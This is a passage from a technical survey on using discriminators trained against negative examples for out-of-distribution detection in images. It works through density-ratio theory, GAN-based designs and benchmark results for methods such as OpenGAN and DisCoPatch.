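The left side rises with D(x), so D ranks inputs in the same order as the density ratio. The discriminator's logit, the number it converts to a probability, equals log p_data(x) − log p_neg(x). The likelihood-ratio scores described earlier estimate the same difference with two generative models. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a discriminator in this way to judge individual pixels of an image. It substitutes a collection of other outliers for the real OOD distribution, which is unknown.

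The two sets need not be the same size. With λ negatives for every training image, the best output is p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + λ p_neg(x)). Where the training data are three times as dense as the negatives, D is 0.75 if λ = 1 but 0.25 if λ = 9. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ranking of inputs is the same for any λ above zero. An output of 0.5 has no special meaning as a threshold, because the density ratio it corresponds to depends on how many negatives the designer chose to use.

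### Why the density ratio gives the best ranking

Suppose the OOD inputs that a system meets in use have density p_OOD(x). The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that, among all rules that accept at most a given share of OOD inputs, a threshold on p_data(x) / p_OOD(x) accepts the most ID inputs.

The proof, whose main idea appears in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), turns the problem into maximizing a single value. For a threshold t, a rule's value is the share of ID inputs it accepts minus t times the share of OOD inputs it accepts. Accepting an input x adds p_data(x) − t p_OOD(x) to this value, so the rule with the highest value accepts exactly the inputs for which this amount is positive, which are those with a density ratio above t. If another rule accepted more ID inputs without accepting more OOD inputs, it would have a higher value, which is impossible.

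This holds for every t, so a single ranking is best at every threshold. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* states the result in this form. Therefore, no other score has a higher AUROC, and a perfectly trained discriminator is an optimal OOD detector if its negatives have the same distribution as the OOD inputs it will receive.

Even the optimal ranking will make many mistakes if the two distributions overlap heavily. The theorem also applies to the true ratio, which a network only estimates. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) found that with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, several earlier neural estimators gave near-OOD images scores that overlapped considerably with those of ID images.

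The density ratio also contains no information about the classifier, as Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) stress in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. If the aim is to abstain where the classifier is likely to be wrong, the best score is the classifier's expected loss on each input, which can be high even for an ordinary input. The paper compares fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10 images that many people had labeled. The methods that were best at OOD detection were often not the best at finding avoidable classification errors.

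### Density as a discriminator against static

The formula also explains why a density score is equivalent to an ideal discriminator trained against uniform noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a density of 1 everywhere, so the best discriminator against it is

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + λ)

This rises with p_data(x), so both scores rank inputs the same way. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove the equivalence and take it as a reason to expect density scores to do badly on images. There is little reason to think a network would learn much about other photographs from learning to tell photographs from noise.

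The earlier results for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 suggest how little such a discriminator would need to learn. Uniform noise with 256 brightness levels takes 8 bits per dimension, compared with 3.464 for CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 for house numbers. Over 3,072 dimensions, this makes a typical CIFAR-10 image about 10^4,195 times as dense under the model as under uniform noise, and a typical house number about 10^5,189 times as dense. An ideal discriminator with these densities would score both so close to 1 that the scores would differ only thousands of decimal places in, which has no practical effect on the loss. A real network could reach nearly zero loss just by checking whether neighboring pixels are similar.

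The equivalence therefore holds for ideal scores, but trained models may rank images quite differently. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that convergence to the ideal can be infinitely slow.

Even the exact density can give the wrong ranking when the OOD inputs are not uniform, so it is also misleading to call density the best score without mentioning the OOD distribution. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes density estimation as in theory the best possible method of OOD detection, and attributes its failures to the difficulty of estimating densities. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive a condition more general than uniformity. Density gives the same ranking as the ratio only if all inputs with the same ID density also have the same OOD density.

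Järve and colleagues suggest, without proof, that a change of coordinates can always make the OOD inputs uniformly distributed. If such coordinates exist, the ID density measured in them is proportional to the original density ratio, so choosing them requires the same knowledge of the OOD distribution as computing the ratio. They tried a classifier's learned features as the coordinates and trained a diffusion model to estimate density in them. The AUROC was 0.869 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 0.731 with the datasets reversed. The features therefore carry useful information about near-OOD images, but they do not make density a nearly perfect score.

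### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each input is a single number, and the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We train one discriminator on wide negatives, with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and another on one-sided negatives, with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. In both cases there are as many negatives as training examples. The density ratios are

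wide negatives: 3 exp(−4x²/9)

one-sided negatives: exp(4.5 − 3x)

The table gives the output of the best possible discriminator in each case.

| Input x | D with wide negatives | D with one-sided negatives |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | almost 0 | almost 1 |
| −2 | 0.34 | 0.99997 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 6 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With wide negatives, the score decreases as the input moves away from zero in either direction, as it should. With one-sided negatives, the score keeps increasing as the input decreases, so an input of −10 scores higher than almost all of the training data, and any useful threshold would accept it.

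The second discriminator scores −10 correctly. An input of −10 is extremely improbable under the training distribution, but it is about 10^15 times less probable under the negatives, which are centered at 3. The score measures how probable an input is under the training distribution relative to the negatives, not how probable it is under the training distribution alone.

AUROC shows the tradeoffs of each choice of negatives. For example, one set of OOD inputs could be centered at 3 and another at −3, both with standard deviation 1.

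| OOD inputs | AUROC, wide negatives | AUROC, one-sided negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Centered at 3 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| Centered at −3 | 0.967 | 0.017 |

The one-sided negatives match the first set exactly, so 0.983 is the highest AUROC that any score can reach on it. The discriminator trained on these negatives gets almost every comparison wrong on the second set. A discriminator trained on wide negatives is slightly less accurate on the right but performs well on both sides.

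The discriminator with wide negatives also ranks inputs in the same order as the training data's density, since both scores depend only on the distance from zero. Its negatives satisfy the condition of Järve and colleagues even though they are not uniform. Wide negatives are a sensible default in one dimension. For images, negatives spread this broadly would be mostly static and would have the weakness already described.

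### The paradox of the perfect generator

A GAN's generator can supply negatives much closer to the data, but the discriminator would become useless if the generator succeeded completely. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that, with unlimited capacity, the training game has a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the training distribution exactly. The two densities are then equal, so the formula gives D(x) = 1/2 for every input that distribution can produce, and the discriminator cannot rank these inputs.

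Where both densities are zero, the formula becomes 0/0. These inputs contribute nothing to the loss, so the discriminator can output anything for them, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that it need not even be defined there. So if digits and shoes do not overlap and the generator matches the digit distribution perfectly, the loss does not determine the score of any shoe.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017) prove a related result in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*. They study a classifier trained mostly on unlabeled data, with K ordinary classes and one extra for generated images. When the generator is perfect, any classifier that is optimal on the labeled examples has a counterpart that makes the same class predictions and is also optimal on the full GAN objective. The added objective therefore cannot rule out a classifier that generalizes badly.

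*Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes how the problem would develop during training. At first the generator produces something close to noise, so the discriminator's boundary lies far from the data. The boundary tightens as the generated images improve. Late in training, the discriminator's outputs approach 1/2 and detection gets worse. If this is right, the best discriminator for rejecting inputs may come from partway through training.

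### Why real discriminators are not constant

In practice, trained discriminators do not output 1/2 everywhere. Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018) give several reasons in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*: the networks have limited capacity, the training set is finite, and training often stops early. It may also be harder for a generator to produce a distribution than for a discriminator to detect errors in it.

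At the end of training, the discriminator still holds useful information that can be used to filter the generator's output. In one test, the data formed 25 small clusters in a plane, and filtering raised the share of generated points close to a cluster from 70% to 90%. This is evidence that a discriminator can recognize its own generator's errors, which are much closer to the data than an image of a shoe is to images of digits.

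Han, Chen and Liu (2020), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, give a more precise account based on the finite training set. They analyze the Wasserstein GAN, in which the discriminator, called a critic, can output any real number. Its outputs for two images may differ by no more than the distance between the images. Training raises the critic's average output on the training images and lowers it on the generated ones. At any point x where the generator can produce samples, the best critic is

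D(x) = the largest value of D(x_i) − distance(x, x_i) over all training images x_i

The critic gives x the lowest output the constraint allows. For example, suppose two training points lie at 0 and 10 on a line, and the critic outputs 5 at both. A generated point at 3 must score at least 5 − 3 = 2 because of the first point and at least 5 − 7 = −2 because of the second. The lowest score that meets both requirements is 2, so the critic outputs 2. The output therefore falls with distance from the training images, as a rejection score should.

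This result resolves part of the paradox, because a generator with a continuous distribution cannot match a finite list of images exactly. But the formula applies only to inputs that the generator can produce. Han and colleagues prove that the objective does not depend on the critic's values at inputs that are neither training images nor possible generator outputs.

The direction of the generator's errors also matters. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where the training data has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the generator might get the mean right but the standard deviation slightly wrong.

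| Generator's standard deviation | D at 0 | D at 3 | D at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (too little variety) | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.99999 |
| 1.0 (perfect) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 (too much variety) | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.0002 |

An imperfect generator does not guarantee a useful score. If the generator's samples vary slightly more than the training data, the best discriminator rejects distant inputs. If they vary slightly less, it gives distant inputs the highest scores, because generated samples are even rarer there than training data. GANs typically fail in this second way, through mode collapse.

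### The mixture generator

Kliger and Fleishman (2018), in *Novelty Detection with GAN*, answer the paradox by asking for a generator that is imperfect in a particular way. Their mixture generator has the distribution

p_neg(x) = π p_other(x) + (1 − π) p_data(x)

A share π of the generator's samples come from another distribution, p_other, and the rest look like training data. There must also be a region where p_other is greater than p_data and p_data is very low. The generator with a standard deviation of 0.9 in the table doesn't meet this requirement, because it is denser than the data only near the center, where training examples are common.

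Their Proposition 1 says that if p_other is the distribution of the novel inputs met in use, the best discriminator is also an optimal novelty detector. The proof substitutes the mixture into the density ratio:

(1 − D(x)) / D(x) = π p_other(x) / p_data(x) + (1 − π)

The right side increases with p_other(x) / p_data(x), so ranking by D gives the same order as ranking by this ideal ratio for any π above zero. Mixing ordinary training images into the negatives therefore doesn't change the ideal ranking. Kliger and Fleishman take the idea from earlier work on detecting novelty with an unlabeled mix of ordinary and novel examples.

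By the proposition, a discriminator can output values close to 1/2 on the data and still be an excellent detector. Suppose π is 0.1. D is then 1/1.9, or about 0.526, where novel inputs never occur, 0.5 where novel inputs and training data are equally dense, and close to zero where novel inputs are far more common. Inputs more typical of the data than of the novel distribution therefore all score between 0.5 and 0.526. A small error in the network's output could change their order, and the problem gets worse as π shrinks. At π = 0 the generator is perfect and D is 1/2 wherever it is defined, so it cannot distinguish novel inputs from the data.

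### Does the generator produce the right novel data?

Proposition 1 follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but it assumes a generator that produces the novel data, which is the hardest part of the problem. Kliger and Fleishman acknowledge that designing such a generator is impossible without examples of the novel data or knowledge of its distribution. Uniform noise would be easy to generate, but they consider it an inefficient way to cover a space with so many dimensions. They instead aim to generate samples that closely surround the training data.

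They get such samples by feature matching, which trains the generator to produce images whose average features, taken from a middle layer of the discriminator, match those of real images. Matching an average is a weak requirement. If half the real images have a feature value of −1 and half have a value of 1, a generator whose images all have a value of 0 matches the average, though none of its images is realistic.

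Kliger and Fleishman expect feature matching to yield a mixture because of experiments by Dai and colleagues. In one, the data formed spirals in a plane. Many generated points landed on the spirals and the rest were scattered close around them, much as the mixture generator requires. But Dai and colleagues also identified two ways this can go wrong. Where the generator is denser than the data, even the best discriminator labels genuine examples as fake. And if the generator collapses to a few kinds of sample, as it did in their experiments with high-dimensional data, it leaves gaps that contain no negatives.

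Dai and colleagues proposed a stricter ideal, the complement generator, which fills a bounded region around the data but avoids the data itself. They built one for the spirals by drawing points uniformly from a box and discarding those on the data. The boundaries between classes and the boundary around the data were both almost perfect. This is good evidence that covering the surroundings works, at least in two dimensions. However, they wanted to improve classification from few labels, so their theorem about complement generators concerns the boundaries between known classes, not the rejection of inputs beyond the box.

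*Fence GAN* (2019) places the negatives more deliberately, by training the generator to produce samples for which the discriminator's output is close to a chosen value α, so that they form a tight fence around the data. Training penalizes samples that are well inside the data or far from it. A complete fence would prevent the one-sided failure in the example above, but there would still be no negatives in the space beyond the fence.

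Training can improve rejection of inputs unlike the negatives it used. When Hein and colleagues trained a classifier with smoothed noise, it became much better at rejecting house numbers. *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (2018) argues that a discriminator can detect only anomalies that resemble what its generator produced during training, which is too strong as a general rule. Generators also sometimes produce novel content by accident. Kliger and Fleishman cite an earlier experiment in which a GAN trained on MNIST digits generated Latin letters. Such a generator might help a discriminator reject letters, but that is no particular reason to expect it to reject shoes. For images, the premise of Proposition 1 is at best partly true, and how well the discriminator works has to be tested by experiment.

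### Far from both the data and the negatives

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend negatives that could in principle fall anywhere in the input space, because the ideal score is then defined for every possible input. This solves the problem only in theory. Even if each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST-sized image could only be black or white, there would be about 10^236 possible images. Any real set of negatives leaves nearly all of them without a nearby example, so the measured loss gives no information about the right output for those images.

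Santhanam and Grnarova (2018) illustrate the result in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*. They trained a GAN on two clusters of points in a plane and mapped the discriminator's output. The discriminator appeared to give high scores to some areas where it had seen neither real nor generated points. They still proposed using discriminators to detect adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. They argued that such images are unlikely to fall in those high-scoring areas. That claim applies only to adversarial examples and needs its own evidence.

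The discriminator's score far from its training examples depends on how the network extrapolates from them. Limiting how quickly the score can change, as in the Wasserstein GAN, gives some control close to known examples, but the range of possible scores widens with distance. If the score can change by at most one unit per unit of distance, an input at distance 50 from the nearest example could still score up to 50 higher or lower than that example.

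The result of Hein and colleagues also applies to a discriminator built from ReLU units. Far enough along almost any straight line from the origin, the logit changes at a constant rate. Unless that rate is zero, D tends to 0 or 1, and the loss does not determine which.

In the example with one-sided negatives, the ideal logit is the straight line 4.5 − 3x, which a ReLU network can represent exactly. If the network learns this line, it will assign inputs at −10, −100 and −1,000 increasingly high probabilities of being training data. With wide negatives, the outermost examples on both sides are nearly all negatives, so the logit will probably fall with distance from the center in both directions, and distant inputs will be rejected. But fewer than one negative in 10,000 lies more than 12 from the center, and a network whose logit turned upward beyond the outermost example would have the same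 training loss.

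## Discriminators trained and tested as rejection scores

Researchers have to test which inputs a discriminator rejects beyond those it trained on, and they have tried quite different negative examples in training. Kliger and Fleishman used generated images. *OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021) also used generated examples, but worked with a classifier's features instead of pixels and used real outliers to choose among the discriminators from a single training run. Bitterwolf and colleagues used millions of real photographs. *DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) used both generated images and blurry copies of the training images.

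| Design | Negatives | Input to the discriminator | ID data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kliger and Fleishman | Generated images | Whole images | MNIST, CIFAR-10 |
| Kong and Ramanan | Generated images or features, sometimes with real outliers | Pixels or classifier features | MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, Cityscapes |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | Photographs from OpenImages | Whole images | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 |
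| Caetano and colleagues | Reconstructed and generated patches | 64 patches of one image | ImageNet |

### A classifier with a class for fakes

Kliger and Fleishman's network both classifies an input and scores its novelty. For MNIST it has eleven outputs, one for each digit and one for "fake". Each training step uses labeled digits, unlabeled digits and generated images. The loss is low when the network gives a high probability to the right class for a labeled digit, to the ten digit classes combined for an unlabeled digit, and to "fake" for a generated image. The step then updates the generator using the feature matching described earlier. After training, the score is the total probability of the digit classes divided by the probability of "fake", so an image given a 90% probability of being real scores 9.

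The network had labels for only 100 examples of each digit. For comparison, Kliger and Fleishman trained an ordinary classifier with the same architecture. They scored inputs by its softmax confidence, the entropy of its prediction, or the distance to the nearest training examples in its feature space.

In one MNIST test, each digit in turn was left out of training and treated as novel, while the other nine were used for training. The left-out digit is a near-OOD class.

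| Score | Mean AUROC over the ten held-out digits | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GAN discriminator | 0.971 | 0.936 |
| Entropy of an ordinary classifier | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.963 | 0.946 |
| Distance to five nearest neighbors | 0.924 | 0.811 |
| Distance to the nearest neighbor | 0.846 | 0.680 |

Every score did worst on the digit 4, probably because many 4s look like 9s. The discriminator had the highest AUROC for seven of the ten digits, but its average lead over entropy was only 0.007. Each score has one AUROC per digit, with no measure of how much it varies between training runs, so a lead this small could be partly luck.

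The discriminator also beat the other scores on Omniglot characters and the printed letters of notMNIST. Another test used digits and letters from a separate collection, ICDAR 2003, with the digits as ID inputs. Kliger and Fleishman left out nine characters that look like digits, such as o, l and S. This makes the test cleaner, but it removes the letters that a digit classifier would be most likely to mistake for digits.

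The discriminator's AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from each of the 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100 classes ranged from 0.738 for one of the two vehicle groups to 0.893 for trees. It had the highest AUROC in 13 groups and averaged 0.805 over all 20, against 0.791 for entropy. Some overlap between the datasets, such as buses with trucks and wolves with dogs, lowers every AUROC. Even so, generated negatives improved little on an ordinary classifier's output for near-OOD images.

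### Which discriminator to keep

A GAN's discriminator keeps changing as its generator changes, so the result depends on when training stops. Kong and Ramanan saved copies of the discriminator, called checkpoints, over 50 passes through the training data and measured how well each one separated known classes from unknown ones. The best checkpoints came from the middle of training. The last checkpoint and the one with the lowest training error were both poor choices.

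In Kong and Ramanan's experiments, the discriminators easily recognized the generated images, even though those images had realistic colors and shapes. Across checkpoints, accuracy on generated images was unrelated to accuracy on unknown classes. These results point to a different problem from the one Kong and Ramanan propose, the paradox of the perfect generator, in which the discriminator can no longer tell generated images from real ones. Once a discriminator recognizes nearly all its negatives, the loss gives little guidance on how to score other inputs, and those scores can drift as training continues. Kong and Ramanan also blame the general instability of GAN training, which fits this account better.

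Their remedy is to keep a validation set of real outliers and select the checkpoint that best separates them from ID images. This breaks the premise that no real outliers are available, which was the reason for using a generator, but selection uses them much more sparingly than training does. A choice among 50 checkpoints conveys at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of information about the outliers, while training on them can change every weight in the network.

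Kong and Ramanan tested whether the outliers used for selection have to resemble those the system will receive in practice. They used Tiny ImageNet as the ID dataset and CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST and Cityscapes as four sets of outliers. They used each set in turn for selection or training, then tested on all four. The table averages the twelve tests in which the outliers used for selection or training came from a different dataset than the test outliers.

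| Discriminator | Role of the real outliers | Average AUROC | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generator, pixels | Training | 0.512 | 0.100 |
| No generator, features | Training | 0.893 | 0.699 |
| GAN, pixels | Selection only | 0.944 | 0.550 |
| GAN, features | Selection only | 0.980 | 0.934 |
| GAN, pixels | Training | 0.959 | 0.835 |
| GAN, features | Training | 0.980 | 0.967 |

Without a generator, the pixel discriminator was barely better than chance on outliers from a new dataset. After training on Cityscapes street scenes, its AUROC on MNIST was 0.100, so it ranked a handwritten digit above a Tiny ImageNet photograph nine times out of ten. Generated negatives largely corrected this one-sided failure, which also appeared in the earlier one-dimensional example.

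Selecting checkpoints with mismatched outliers also worked well on features, but it failed once on pixels, where the checkpoint that did best on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of only 0.550 on MNIST. Kong and Ramanan warn that an unnoticed bias in the validation set could ruin the detector. The GANs trained on real outliers did well with their last checkpoint, so late checkpoints are not always bad. Using real outliers for either selection or training seems to prevent the worst failures.

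These tests are relatively easy because digits, house numbers and street scenes are mostly very different from Tiny ImageNet's subjects. Kong and Ramanan also resized every image to 64×64 pixels. Enlarging a small image makes it smoother, which might let a pixel discriminator reject it without using its content.

*Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (2025), which used a GAN discriminator's output to recognize unfamiliar inputs to a wearable robot, also found GAN training delicate. To keep the discriminator from learning faster than the generator, the researchers updated it less often, lowered its learning rate and limited how sharply its output could change. The results were still sensitive to these choices, and ensembles of other networks did better.

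Some newer designs still use real outliers. *SAGEGAN* (2026), an image-based malware detector, adds the discriminator's logit to a measure of how well the GAN reconstructs the input. The paper's own score has the opposite sign, so higher values indicate more suspicious inputs. The detector's threshold is chosen on a labeled validation set that includes real malware, so its final decisions depend on known outliers.

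### Memorized training images

A discriminator can also learn to recognize its training images instead of the distribution they came from. The forum post *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?* discusses a test of this from the paper on BigGAN, a large GAN trained on ImageNet. The discriminator classified more than 98% of its training images as real, but only 50–55% of ImageNet's validation images, which it had not trained on. The BigGAN paper calls the validation result no better than random guessing and concludes that the discriminator memorizes its training set.

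The poster asks why the figure isn't lower. Every validation image is real, so a discriminator that accepted only images it had memorized would classify 0% of them as real. A commenter replies that a coin flip would get 50% on a two-way choice. Neither argument shows how well the discriminator ranks images, because that also depends on the scores of the images it should reject. If 52% of validation images and 2% of generated images scored above 0.5, the AUROC between the two groups could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.99.

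A threshold of 0.5 on the discriminator's output accepts more than 98% of BigGAN's training images, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them must be at least as strict. It would reject at least 45% of new ImageNet photographs, even though they are all in-distribution. The threshold therefore needs to be chosen using in-distribution images that the discriminator did not train on.

Memorization should be less of a problem with more data. BigGAN's training was much more stable on JFT-300M, a far larger image collection, but the post cites no report of how that discriminator scored new images.

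### Pixels and features

The feature version of OpenGAN starts with an ordinary classifier trained on the known classes. The classifier's last layer before the logits outputs 512 numbers for each image, and the discriminator takes these as input instead of the pixels. The generator then only has to produce a realistic list of such numbers, which is much easier than producing a realistic image. The discriminator is small, at about 2 MB.

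To compare the two versions, Kong and Ramanan divided the classes of each dataset into known and unknown. They used six known and four unknown classes for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and 20 known and 180 unknown classes for Tiny ImageNet. They averaged the AUROC values over five random divisions.

| Dataset | Softmax confidence | Nearest neighbor, pixels | Nearest neighbor, features | GAN discriminator, pixels | GAN discriminator, features |
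|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.977 | 0.931 | 0.981 | 0.987 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | 0.886 | 0.534 | 0.888 | 0.881 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.757 | 0.544 | 0.801 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.577 | 0.528 | 0.692 | 0.795 | 0.907 |

On Tiny ImageNet, using a classifier's features instead of pixels raised the discriminator's AUROC from 0.795 to 0.907. Features also improved the nearest-neighbor score on every dataset, so much of the benefit comes from them rather than the GAN. Two photographs of the same kind of animal can differ in almost every pixel, but a classifier's features are more alike for images with similar content. Kong and Ramanan found that known and unknown classes overlapped more in the logits than in the layer before them, presumably because logits contain little information except what separates the known classes.

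The discriminator's output was also a better score than reconstruction error, the more common choice in GAN-based detection. With a related GAN that also learns to encode images, replacing reconstruction error with the discriminator's output raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.822 to 0.880 with pixels and from 0.976 to 0.993 with features.

In these near-OOD tests, the outliers used to select a checkpoint came from the same unknown classes as the test outliers, and apparently from the same validation set. The AUROCs of 0.97 on CIFAR-10, which look much better than Kliger and Fleishman's results, therefore show how well the best checkpoint can do. They don't measure how well a system would do if its designers had no examples of the unknown classes.

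Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested OpenGAN with all ten CIFAR-10 classes as ID data. They used SVHN to select the checkpoint and averaged the results over eight other datasets, including MNIST, scenes and flowers. The feature version had an AUROC of 0.971, and the pixel version had 0.818. Most of these datasets are farther from CIFAR-10 than the held-out CIFAR-10 classes were in the original test, so one would expect a higher AUROC than in that test. One likely reason for the drop is that the outliers used to select the checkpoint differed from those used for testing.

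They also point out a flaw in OpenGAN's scoring. Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales each internal feature using its mean and spread over a batch of images. After training, a network normally switches to fixed averages recorded during training. OpenGAN doesn't, so an image's score depends on which other images are in its batch. Foreign images tested in a batch of their own can therefore affect one another's scores, which wouldn't happen if they arrived one at a time among ordinary inputs. The retest followed OpenGAN's procedure, so its figures have the same flaw. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also found that deliberate changes too small to alter an image's content can push a discriminator's AUROC below chance.

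A harder test on Cityscapes was to recognize individual pixels belonging to objects outside the 19 known classes, such as strollers. With real outliers used only for selection, the GAN discriminator had an AUROC of 0.549 on pixels. Using features raised this to 0.709, still slightly below the 0.721 of softmax confidence. Training on unknown objects from ten images raised the feature version to 0.761, and 2,900 images raised it to 0.885. A discriminator trained on real outliers without a generator reached 0.861, so most of the improvement came from having relevant outliers.

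### Real photographs as negatives

Instead of a generator, Bitterwolf and colleagues used about 8.9 million photographs from OpenImages, a varied collection, shrunk to CIFAR's 32×32 pixels. Their network has ten outputs for the CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh for the discriminator's logit. The layout is similar to Kliger and Fleishman's, except that the eleventh output does not take probability from the classes. The classifier and the discriminator have separate losses and share all layers except the last.

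Each training step used 128 CIFAR-10 images and 256 OpenImages photographs, with the losses averaged to give both groups equal weight. The researchers also trained a discriminator without a classifier. The table gives the FPR95 of both discriminators and of softmax confidence from an ordinary classifier.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Discriminator trained alone | Discriminator sharing a network |
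|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages (new images) | 63.71% | 0.00% | 0.04% |
| Uniform noise | 17.51% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Smooth noise | 65.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| LSUN classrooms | 50.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CelebA | 76.00% | 8.68% | 0.87% |
| SVHN | 47.87% | 6.21% | 4.65% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.44% | 65.77% | 53.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.43% | 83.79% | 77.50% |

The shared discriminator rejected all the noise, even though its training negatives were photographs, and accepted only 4.65% of house numbers. It rejected all 300 LSUN classrooms, but with so few images the true acceptance rate could be as high as about 1%. It performed much better than softmax confidence on far-OOD images.

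On CIFAR-100, the same discriminator accepted 77.5% of images, more than the 60.4% accepted using softmax confidence. A score that ignored its input would accept 95%. When Bitterwolf and colleagues swapped the two CIFAR datasets, the shared discriminator accepted 95.25% of the near-OOD images, so at this threshold it was no better than chance. It still rejected all the noise and classroom images and accepted only 10.77% of house numbers. This is strong evidence that success on far-OOD inputs does not imply success on near-OOD ones, because the network, training and threshold were the same in each case.

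The shared discriminator's mean FPR95 for CIFAR-10, excluding OpenImages, was 19.56%, compared with 53.01% for softmax confidence. This average hides the problem because four of its seven datasets are noise, classrooms or faces, on which the discriminator made almost no errors.

The results for 80 Million Tiny Images suggest why CIFAR-100 is so difficult. Both CIFAR datasets were drawn from this collection, which, like OpenImages, covers a very wide range of subjects. The discriminator accepted 53.93% of images from 80 Million Tiny Images but only 0.04% of new OpenImages photographs. OpenImages contains many dogs and cars, so a discriminator that responded only to whether an image showed one of the ten classes would have accepted more of its photographs. The discriminator probably relies heavily on differences in how the photographs in the two collections were framed and shrunk, which would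 not help it reject CIFAR-100 images because they have the same origin as CIFAR-10 images.

If so, better training against the same negatives would not solve the problem. The ideal discriminator accepts whatever is much more common in the training data than among the negatives, which may include images of new classes in CIFAR's style. Sharing layers with the classifier lowered the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 83.79% to 77.50%, perhaps because those layers had to represent the objects in the images. Multiplying the discriminator's output by the classifier's confidence lowered it further, to 58.80%, but nearly doubled the FPR95 on house numbers.

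In *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022) gradually moved test images away from the training data. They trained a GAN on 10,000 synthetic gray images, half with a bright spot on a noisy background and half with noise alone, then replaced a growing share of the pixels in test images with black or white ones. The discriminator flagged more images as the corruption increased. Its detection rate was close to that of a Bayesian neural network, which measures how much its predictions vary when its weights are resampled. The two methods differed mainly when between 5% and 30% of the pixels were corrupted, so a test with only heavy corruption would have given little reason to prefer either one.

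### Blurry negatives and patches

DisCoPatch aims to detect small changes in images. Caetano and colleagues train a discriminator alongside a VAE, which reconstructs each image from a short code and can also generate new images from random codes. The discriminator learns to distinguish real images from the reconstructions and the generated images. The VAE's loss includes the reconstruction error, a penalty that keeps its codes close to a standard normal distribution, and a term that is lower when the discriminator classifies the VAE's output as real.

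VAE reconstructions are usually blurry because the code is too short to record every detail, and averaging the possible values of a missing detail reduces the expected reconstruction error. Suppose a pixel beside an edge is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), given the code. Guessing either value gives an average squared error of 0.5, while guessing middle gray gives 0.25. The decoder therefore learns to output gray along the edge, which blurs it.

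These reconstructions are useful negatives because they have the same content as the training images but less fine detail. The discriminator can't reject them by their subject, so it has to learn how much detail a real photograph contains. Generated images often have too much fine detail or the wrong kind, and Caetano and colleagues expect them to help with corruptions such as added noise. As the VAE improves, both sets of negatives become more like real photographs.

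The network takes 64×64-pixel patches cut at random from 256×256 images. During training, each batch mixes patches from many images. At test time, 64 patches from one image form a batch, and the average of their outputs is the image's score. Batch normalization uses the statistics of that batch, as in OpenGAN, but here no other test image can affect the score. The deployed system needs only the discriminator, which is 25 MB.

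Caetano and colleagues hypothesize that real and artificial images have distinct batch statistics, which the discriminator can use. How it uses them is not obvious, because normalization subtracts the batch mean and so removes some of the information that would distinguish an unusual image. They leave analyzing individual layers to future work.

The table gives results with ImageNet as the ID dataset. Its last column gives the highest AUROC among eight other detectors, most of them much larger.

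| Test images | Type | AUROC, DisCoPatch | FPR95, DisCoPatch | Best other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near-OOD | 0.958 | 19.8% | 0.894 |
| NINCO | Near-OOD | 0.943 | 39.0% | 0.937 |
| iNaturalist | Far-OOD | 0.991 | 3.6% | 0.999 |
| Textures | Far-OOD | 0.964 | 18.9% | 0.980 |
| OpenImage-O | Far-OOD | 0.944 | 29.7% | 0.977 |
| Corrupted ImageNet | Covariate shift | 0.972 | 10.6% | 0.913 |

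The paper's abstract and conclusion give its main result, the AUROC for covariate shift, as 95.5%, but its results table gives 97.2%, and the main text does not explain the difference. Either figure would be the highest in the comparison. The abstract's 95.0% for near-OOD detection matches the average of the two near-OOD rows. On NINCO, the detector with the second-highest AUROC had a lower FPR95 (28.9%) than the detector with the highest.

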